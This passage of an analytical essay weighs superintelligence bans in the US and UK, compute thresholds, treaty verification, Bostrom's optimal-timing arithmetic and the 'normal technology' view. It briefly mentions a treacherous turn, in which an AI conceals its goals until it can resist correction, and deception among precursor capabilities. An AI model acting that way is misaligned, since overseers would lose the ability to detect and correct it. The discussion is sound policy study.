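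The calculation assumes that *S* stays the same when development slows. If researchers learn about control mainly by studying the newest models, slowing development would also slow safety research, and a full stop might be worse still. This is probably the best reason to prefer pacing to prohibition. But it assumes that researchers can find the newest models' faults while the models are still weak enough to correct, and Bostrom's treacherous turn is a reason to doubt that.

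Prohibitionists also distrust companies' voluntary pledges. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and says none of them has taken meaningful steps to honour them. That is too harsh, since OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after the summer's security incidents. Representative Casar, in Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), says that no other industry is governed by companies' own tolerance for risk. This is an argument against voluntary slowing, though, and a law capping the pace of development would answer it without a permanent ban.

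### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Several people who work on AI endorsed his bill, including the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who was not speaking for his employer. Scholz said in a statement that existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path, according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times.

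Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accompanied the bill's announcement on September 3. By the time they introduced the bill about three weeks later, its definition of superintelligence had become stricter. The British bill takes a different approach.

| Definition | What a system must be able to do | A system it might cover |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | Vastly outperform the best humans in practically every field | Nothing that exists |
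| Sanders–Casar summary, September 3 | Match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or disempower humanity | Arguably, some current frontier models |
| Sanders–Casar bill as introduced | Exceed human performance in most domains, or destroy or disempower humanity | An AGI slightly better than people |
| Sobel's bill | Seriously damage UK security by disabling or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | A powerful program that can only hack |

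The summary's wording would have been a poor basis for a ban on superintelligence. Frontier models already match most people at translation, programming and many kinds of examination, and a court could easily call that a broad range. The summary also included systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. The introduced version is better but still requires much less than Bostrom's, because a system could meet it by exceeding human performance only slightly, and only in most domains. It also matters which humans the system is compared with. A model may know more medicine than the average adult but less than a good doctor, so this choice could determine whether the ban applies in a few years or in several decades.

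The bill's alternative test, the power to destroy or disempower humanity, is closer to what its sponsors fear, but nobody can safely test for it. In remarks that Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar* transcribes, Casar has also described the target in a third way, as AI that humans cannot control or turn off. Under that description, a company that had solved the control problem could legally build a superintelligence, although the bill's performance test would forbid it.

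The temporary pause instead depends on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which a cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach in about 29 days. Counting operations is practical because a developer knows the total before training starts, but can only discover what a model can do afterwards. However, the count is a poor measure of danger. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023 and would exceed the threshold. Another Senate bill, which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) reproduces, sets its threshold at 10²⁶, about five times the estimate for GPT-4, and so would not cover that model.

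The pause would stop much of the ordinary work of today's leading companies. Read literally, it would prevent a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous flaw. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year, according to The Standard. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using only about 1.25 × 10²⁴. The department would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover equally capable models, while companies would presumably lobby it to raise the threshold.

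The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The deception criterion is the hardest to limit to advanced systems, since any competent chatbot can write a convincing lie. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs, so he presumably intends a narrower criterion, but the department would have to define it in its rules.

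Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that, after the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department and would have to submit its plans before development began. Companies that broke the law could lose their charters. Some individuals would risk a ten-year ban from the AI industry, and others would risk the prison terms, which the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

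The bill's prospects improved in November 2026, though probably not by enough. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that the day after Democrats won both chambers, Yassamin Ansari, one of the House sponsors, asked her party to put the pause and the ban at the top of its agenda. But the bill was still in committee, and unfinished bills lapse when the Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would need to introduce it again. If it then passed, the president, who has promised to encourage superintelligence, would have to sign it, or two-thirds of both chambers would have to override his veto.

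### The British bill

Sobel introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on September 8, 2026. ControlAI wrote it with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, and presents it in its *UK ASI Draft Bill* as a first step towards an international agreement.

The bill defines superintelligence by the damage it could do to the state, without mentioning intelligence. That avoids arguments about which humans a machine has to outperform, but it also includes narrow systems. A program that could only disable police and military networks might qualify, although Bostrom's definition would exclude it, as it does Deep Blue. An earlier amendment from Sobel would probably have excluded such a program too. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes that amendment as requiring a superintelligence to be able to "escape human oversight" as well as threaten national security and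 international stability.

Most of the practical effect would come from the bill's rules on precursors. In the draft text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, these fall into three groups:

- **Resources**, chiefly computing power. Large suppliers would have to record who used it, how much they used and, as far as they knew, what for.
- **Skills**, meaning the ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills.
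- **Accelerants**, chiefly automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Intentionally pursuing this would be a crime in itself.

The rules on skills would affect companies immediately. If a developer's work materially improved one of these skills, a court would presume a substantial risk that it could help create a superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that the developer ignored the risk, or went ahead where a reasonable person would have stopped. But a model that gets better at finding software faults to fix will usually get better at finding faults to exploit, so companies could have trouble improving the first skill without the second.

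An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would normally also order the model destroyed. A developer could not escape conviction by showing that it had meant well or followed a voluntary safety code.

Critics object that it is unclear exactly what such laws forbid. When the House of Lords discussed superintelligence in January 2026, Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) recorded "ongoing debate regarding its definition and whether it is achievable". Prohibitionists can answer that courts already apply loose words such as "reasonable" and "reckless", and that regulations can fill in the details. The British draft would make ministers publish the evidence for each precaution and review it at least every six months. Their answer is reasonable for audits or fines,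 but weaker where the penalty is life imprisonment, because people need to know beforehand which experiments would be criminal.

The government prefers to monitor the problem. During the same discussion, a minister, Baroness Lloyd, pointed to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tracks capabilities that would test the limits of human control (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers later asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's ban. The government thinks a ban is the wrong approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026) but is considering narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Parliament scheduled the bill's next debate for November 13. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, and Sobel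 expected this one mainly to force the government to confront the threat.

### Checking compliance across borders

A national ban can't stop foreign companies from developing superintelligence. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, and RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) asks who would enforce a worldwide ban. The American bill would require the government to seek agreements with other countries, and its sponsors also want export controls. If Trump is right that the United States leads China "by a lot", a short pause might be safe even without a treaty, because American companies could stop for a while without being overtaken. But the lead would eventually run out, so a permanent ban needs other countries to join.

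Miotti thinks governments could monitor such a treaty because advanced AI depends on a few suppliers. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

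Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are answering users' questions or training a forbidden model. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of the model they are training, and that the developer keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors could then repeat parts of the training to see whether the snapshots matched the record. They would need to know where the chips were, and governments would have to let them in.

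Yudkowsky and Soares want much tighter limits than either bill. They suggest that nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight chips running at 10¹⁵ operations a second each would take about 40 years to reach the American bill's threshold. They set the limit so low because nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence needs, and because better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed. For the same reason, they would outlaw publishing research on more efficient methods. They also want countries to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by force if everything else fails. These limits would make cheating harder, but they would bring many universities and small companies under an inspection system designed for a few very large companies.

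Miotti's model is nuclear arms control, under which no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested their first nuclear weapons after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. That treaty survived a few failures, whereas a ban on superintelligence might fail completely the first time someone broke it. Miotti makes the good point that countries want nuclear weapons because they can control them, and no country should want a machine that could overthrow its own government. But this argument deters only governments that believe it. A government that expected to keep control would see an enormous military advantage in cheating, so a treaty needs its members to agree about the danger as well as inspections.

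### Power for the enforcer

A ban would also need a powerful enforcer. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the new American department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Companies that broke the law could lose intellectual property and other assets. Critics such as RedState see the campaign as a way to give the government control of AI. Sanders replies that a handful of unelected executives already control it. That is true now, but rival companies limit one another, and a single department might not have an equivalent check.

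The worst outcome would be a government that closed every private project and kept its own. This is plausible, since the 2025 Senate bill with the higher threshold lists "potential nationalization" among the options for preventing or managing superintelligence, according to the text on Congress.wiki. ControlAI's draft applies its prohibitions to the Crown, so the British government could not legally build a superintelligence either. A government might still break its own law in secret, and foreign inspectors would have the strongest motive to catch it. International verification could therefore protect citizens from their own government as well as from other countries.

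A more immediate weakness of the American pause is that its length depends on how quickly the new department hires staff and writes rules. The president nominates the heads of federal departments, and could fill the posts quickly and approve weak rules to speed up development, or leave posts empty to punish the industry and keep the pause going for years.

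## The case for building superintelligence without delay

A years-long pause would delay whatever good superintelligence could do, and people who want prompt development argue that lives would be lost as a result. Bostrom has made this argument in different forms since 2003. The Trump administration also wants fast development, but mainly so that the United States builds superintelligence before China does.

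### The closing argument of 2003

Bostrom's advice to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" concludes a short argument. The argument needs four premises, and he stated the first three.

1. **A superintelligence could solve, or help solve, almost any problem.** Bostrom listed disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering, and thought it could give people indefinite lifespans. This assumes that the system works for humanity, and that a shortage of intelligence is the main thing holding cures back.
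2. **If superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it sooner or later.** People will then have to take the gamble at some point. This assumes that no ban lasts forever.
3. **Once it exists, it could reduce other existential risks.** Bostrom's example was advanced nanotechnology in the hands of armies or terrorists.
4. **The risk from superintelligence itself is about the same whenever it arrives.** Bostrom did not state this premise, but his conclusion depends on it.

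Suppose that nanotechnology has a 5 percent chance of destroying humanity if it comes first, and that superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of doing so whenever it comes. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 20 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24 percent. But if researchers used the extra years to cut the risk from superintelligence to below about 15.8 percent, building it later would be safer. Taking great care may require time, and Bostrom gave no rule for weighing care against speed.

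### From the 2014 book to the 2026 paper

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* put more weight on care. It distinguished "state risks", which build up for as long as people stay in a dangerous situation, from "step risks", which come with a single transition. Hurrying reduces exposure to state risks such as nuclear war, but superintelligence is mostly a step risk, so extra years of preparation could help. Bostrom still didn't want AI research to stop, The Register (2015) reported after interviewing him.

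In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence if they care about living long and well. He calls this a person-affecting perspective and leaves future generations for later work. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody does. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who could die tomorrow in a risky operation but will die a little later without it.

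Bostrom's 2014 book had already noted that a person-affecting perspective favours speed. The paper mostly differs by working out in detail what that perspective implies, so Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) overstates the change when it calls the paper "a striking evolution in his thinking".

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With a probability *x* that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer expected life when

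(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

### What a year's delay costs

Never launching is an extreme alternative, and most people who favour delay want to launch later. About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8 billion. If superintelligence would end those deaths, waiting a year costs present people 60 million lives. Cutting the chance of killing everyone by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. So a year's delay is worth it for them only if it cuts that chance by more than 60 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.75 percentage points. (The exact figure is a little lower, because a failed launch would have killed those 60 million too. At a 20 percent risk it is about 0.6 points.)

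A reduction of 0.75 percentage points is easy to achieve if the risk is high and safety research is going well. Someone who thinks a year's work would remove a tenth of the risk should wait if they put the risk at 20 percent, because that is a reduction of two points, but not if they put it at 2 percent, because the reduction would be only 0.2 points.

Slow benefits change the answer less than one might expect. If new treatments take 20 years to reach patients, a year's delay still pushes them back by a year, so it still leads to about a year's worth of additional deaths, but 20 years later. If people discount future benefits by 3 percent a year, those lives count for about 55 percent as much, and the threshold falls to about 0.42 points. The threshold also falls if the treatments reach only some patients, or if ordinary medicine would have saved some of them by then. More than a billion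 people would die during the 20 years however early the launch was, so they would share the risk of an early launch without getting the cure.

Counting future generations makes a much bigger difference. If humanity's survival would allow 99 future people to live for each person alive now, extinction would mean 100 times as many lives lost, while a year's delay would still mean 60 million. The threshold would therefore fall from 0.75 to 0.0075 points. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that, from this impersonal perspective, even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk. But other dangers to humanity also matter more from this perspective. If they had a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, and superintelligence would remove them, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.11 points to be worthwhile, which is still far below 0.75.

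Later years of delay may also add less safety than the first. Suppose the first year cuts the risk by 3 points, the second by 1.5, the third by 0.75 and the fourth by 0.375. With a threshold of about 0.75 points a year, present people should wait two years, would be indifferent about a third, and should refuse a fourth. A four-year pause would cut the risk by an average of 1.4 points a year, well above the threshold, but the fourth year would still cause more deaths than it prevented. With the threshold of 0.11 points, they should wait five years.

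### Bostrom's model of the best delay

Bostrom's timing model makes the same trade-off continuously. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *g* the fraction of the remaining AI risk that safety research removes each year. With *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to

*P*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

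Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. The initial risk does not appear in the formula, so it affects how long people should wait but not the risk they should finally accept. The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column is calculated from the formula.

| Risk removed each year | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Risk at which to stop waiting |
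|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety research is very fast and hardly worthwhile if it is very slow. The result in the last column is harder to accept. If safety improves by 10 percent a year, launching is optimal in the model at a 19 percent chance of killing everyone, because survivors would gain so much.

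The waiting times also depend on a questionable death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, which is more than three times the actual 0.75 percent. Bostrom gets it by spreading deaths evenly over an average remaining life of 40 years, but most people alive now are young or middle-aged and will die later than that implies. Short delays would therefore cause fewer deaths than his model suggests. For a 20 percent initial risk and 10 percent yearly progress, using the actual death rate lengthens the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since today's population will die faster as it ages, but a wait of around a decade is still very different from the 8 months his model recommends.

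Bostrom himself tests other assumptions. With a 50 percent initial risk and 10 percent yearly progress, discounting the future at 3 percent a year lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. It rises again to 8.4 years if each additional year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before.

Bostrom's more detailed version drops the assumption of steady progress. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it to help with the work, so he expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, another year or so of fairly fast progress, and then a slowdown. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though a treacherous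 turn could defeat this plan too.

He also warns that badly designed pauses can backfire. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to pause later. One with an exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could advance very suddenly when the pause ended. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

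Critics objected mainly to what the arithmetic leaves out. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that living people care about more than their own life-years. For example, they want their children to be happy and the world not to end. He also expected people to quote the surgery comparison as vague support for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view. This is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but it also means that the paper's waiting times do not represent his overall advice.

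Another commenter pointed out that a failed launch could be worse than death, for example if a few people used AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The model leaves out such outcomes. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after success would be good, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97 to about 49 percent. Others asked why research on ageing could not save the same lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in that research would justify a longer wait, but said it had been slow so far.

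### The argument from national competition

The American government's case for speed rests on competition with China, so it doesn't depend on superintelligence curing any diseases. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there will probably be no second place. On this view, China will keep developing AI whatever the United States does, so rules that slow American companies mainly help China.

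Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It attributes America's lead to its talent and its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and it treats "global AI dominance" as something to strengthen. Most of the order concerns cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified testing process to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

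The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The administration therefore accepts that the most capable models can be dangerous. But the testing process covers only the models' cyber abilities, and a company that doesn't want to wait can decline to take part.

The White House accord of September 29 covers more dangers, including biological and chemical ones, and calls for companies to prevent their models from hacking other systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord states that it may make sense to turn the voluntary commitments into law over time. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’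 accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. Common standards could keep American companies from undercutting one another on safety, but they do not address the rivalry with China, since all six companies are American.

### Whether winning would help

A common reply is that if nobody could correct a superintelligence's bad goals, as Bostrom feared, it would make little difference which country won the race to build it.

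Suppose that winning with control is worth 1 to the United States, that a Chinese victory with control is worth *v*, and that nobody keeping control is worth 0. If *w* is the chance that the United States wins and *c* is the chance that the winner keeps control, the expected value is

*c* × [*w* + (1 − *w*)*v*].

In an invented example, a careful pace gives *w* = 50 percent and *c* = 90 percent, while racing gives 80 and 70 percent. If a Chinese victory is half as good as an American one (*v* = 0.5), the careful pace is worth 0.675 and racing 0.63. Racing is better only if *v* is below about 0.35, so on these numbers someone should race if they think a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as extinction, but not if they think it would merely be much worse than an American one. The case for racing is also weaker the more speed reduces the chance of control.

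The reply is weaker when applied to ordinary AI, because a country can control a system that finds weaknesses in enemy networks and still gain a great deal from having it first. Since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, much of what he says about winning may be true of the systems his officials have in mind. But it doesn't follow that racing to build superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, makes sense.

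A lead could also help with safety. Bostrom describes how a leading developer could "burn" its lead by using the time before rivals catch up to take extra precautions. He prefers this to a government moratorium because it needs no new regulator and ends on its own. But he thinks the leading developers are only a few months apart, a lead too short for many of the pauses his model recommends. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres were idle.

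The US–China dialogue is still far from that. At their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi also called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's safety risks. But Trump told the other leaders there that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the restriction, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

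The agreed channel for reporting AI incidents could help each government avoid mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

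## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades to do it. Governments racing to build superintelligence and campaigners trying to ban it both expect events inside a few laboratories to decide the outcome, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not.

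"AI as Normal Technology" uses the phrase "normal technology" in three ways. As a description, it means that AI today is a tool that people control. As a prediction, it means that people can stay in control for the foreseeable future without a technical breakthrough, and that the largest economic effects will take decades. As a prescription, it means that governments should regulate AI much as they regulate other powerful technologies. A reader can accept the description and doubt the prediction. Someone who thinks the prediction is probably right still has to decide how to prepare in case it is wrong.

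The name "normal technology" causes confusion. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the name doesn't fit a future Narayanan has described, in which chief executives hand most of their big decisions to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that by "normal" they don't mean mundane or predictable. They don't expect AI progress to stop either. They decline to describe what follows the next few decades, because they think it would be like trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

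### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that a new AI model changes little until people use it. They divide the path from new methods to widespread use into four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, and it may require new laws and new ways of organising work. The legal scholar Paul Ohm gives an example in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. A better language model is an invention and a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, but diffusion happens only when many law firms start using the tool.

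Electricity shows how long the last stage can take. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power made little visible difference to productivity. Factory owners who installed it gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Diffusion is even slower where mistakes can cause serious harm. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, to make decisions about them. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. Hospitals have reason for such caution. A tool for predicting sepsis from the health software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the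 test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had made.

A similar problem holds back AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent may be able to do a task, but not dependably enough for anyone to let it run unsupervised. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability–reliability gap. Long tasks make the gap worse. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, its errors are independent, and it can't correct them, it will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time. To succeed 99 percent of the time, it would have to get each step right 99.99 percent of the time.

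Exam results are a poor guide to this kind of reliability. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but the exam tests recall, and much of a lawyer's hardest work has no single correct answer. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published early evidence, from only two case studies, that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

Self-driving cars are their main example of how slowly the gap closes. The program AlphaZero learned chess in only hours by playing against itself, because losing a game did no harm. Cars also improved through practice, but that took over two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. The most detailed reply comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects superintelligence within years. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may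 only show that current AI learns inefficiently from data. That is a good reason to expect faster learning, but faster learning would do less to shorten testing. Serious crashes are rare, so a company has to drive a car a very long way to show that it is safe, however quickly the car learned.

### How quickly people are adopting AI

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The study estimated a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That is a quarter of the share of hours, so the study apparently assumed that AI makes an hour's work about 25 percent more productive. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent of adults after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept this as proof that AI is spreading faster, because a computer cost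 far more than a chatbot and its owner may have used it for many more hours.

AI Futures Project puts more weight on the number of users. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. It thinks hospitals and courts are the wrong places to look, because the boldest users will set the pace of adoption. It also cites Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after its developer released an untested update. Installing that update required no changes to buildings or equipment. A similar update could turn a chatbot into an agent that spends its users' money or edits their files.

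The two sides are measuring different things, individual use and organisational change. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan has adopted AI, but her hospital has not reorganised its work around it. Economic growth depends mostly on what typical firms do, but one careless user with enough access might be able to cause a disaster, so average adoption is a poor measure of risk.

In the spring of 2026, the economic evidence still favoured Narayanan and Kapoor. The journalist Thompson (2026) noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable. This is strong evidence that AI had not yet caused mass unemployment, but weaker evidence about the next few years, because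 a rapid change would also look small at first.

Thompson also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI still "cannot operate without supervision". This is relevant because, according to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan said he would revise his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

Software firms have adopted AI much faster than the rest of the economy. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) claims that some companies now write very little code by hand, and that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has written about 90 percent of its own code. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that AI products still needed large amounts of manual coding, which now looks outdated. But their theory can account for the change. Programmers face fewer barriers to adopting AI than hospitals do,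 because they already work on computers, can often test a result within minutes and can withdraw a bad version.

Much of the work AI companies do to improve AI is also programming. The AI Futures Project expects adoption inside these companies to matter most, because they have skilled staff and face little regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system that improved its own design would still face obstacles outside the company.

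### Intelligence and power

A technology could spread very quickly and still leave people in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor think people often overlook this when arguing about superintelligence because they confuse intelligence with power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better tools.

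Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They argue that humans would lose control in two steps, with capable systems first gaining power and then using it against human interests. Alignment research tries to prevent the second step, but Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on the first. A company can give a program access only to the files it needs, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. It can also make the program's actions reversible and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety limit. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would either cancel out the benefits of automation or approve actions without properly checking them.

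They also doubt that "superintelligence", as usually conceived, is a coherent idea. They compare AI with people who can use AI as a tool, and expect AI to win decisively at relatively few real tasks, mainly ones like chess where speed of calculation matters. They therefore consider superintelligence a poor basis for policy. To guard against it, governments would centralise control of AI. If the real danger turned out to be companies and governments using AI for their own ends, centralisation would give them more power to abuse.

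Part of the incoherence charge is weak. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale. Size can also mean different things, such as height, weight or volume, but a jumbo jet is still obviously larger than a person. AI Futures Project makes this point in a half-serious paper, which argues that by the same reasoning perhaps no machine can be larger than a person.

The comparison with AI-assisted people has a different problem. Any improvement in AI can also improve the people using it, so AI may never pull ahead, however good it becomes. *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that Kasparov promoted chess teams of a human and a computer after losing to Deep Blue, but by about 2013 the human contributed nothing. If a team does equally well without its human member, its success doesn't show that humans have kept up. The article's other good example is the prediction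 of protein structures, where it says the AI system AlphaFold raised accuracy from about 40 percent to about 90 percent. Human speed was not what had limited accuracy before, so AI has far exceeded people in at least one field besides games.

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that could test their view. They said that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* claims that both predictions are already failing. It reports that language models have overtaken the median public forecaster, are about 20 percent behind the best human forecasters and could draw level by mid-2027. A clear lead would refute the prediction, but drawing level would not. On persuasion, the article cites a study in which GPT-4, when it could personalise its arguments, usually beat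 people in one-to-one debates. People lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the study doesn't test the prediction. The article also mentions suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. These are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor meant, but they don't show that a chatbot is more persuasive than a skilled person.

The distinction between intelligence and power holds despite these objections, but it is reassuring only if people keep limiting AI's power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to do so, because badly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media companies faced much weaker pressure, because it is harder to trace a social harm to an algorithm than a crash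 to a car. A firm might also give its AI agents more freedom because its rivals did, as Kulveit and colleagues feared in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

### The choice between resilience and nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast two policy strategies. Nonproliferation limits who can build or obtain dangerous AI capabilities, for example through licences, export controls on chips or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Resilience prepares society to cope with harm, whatever its source.

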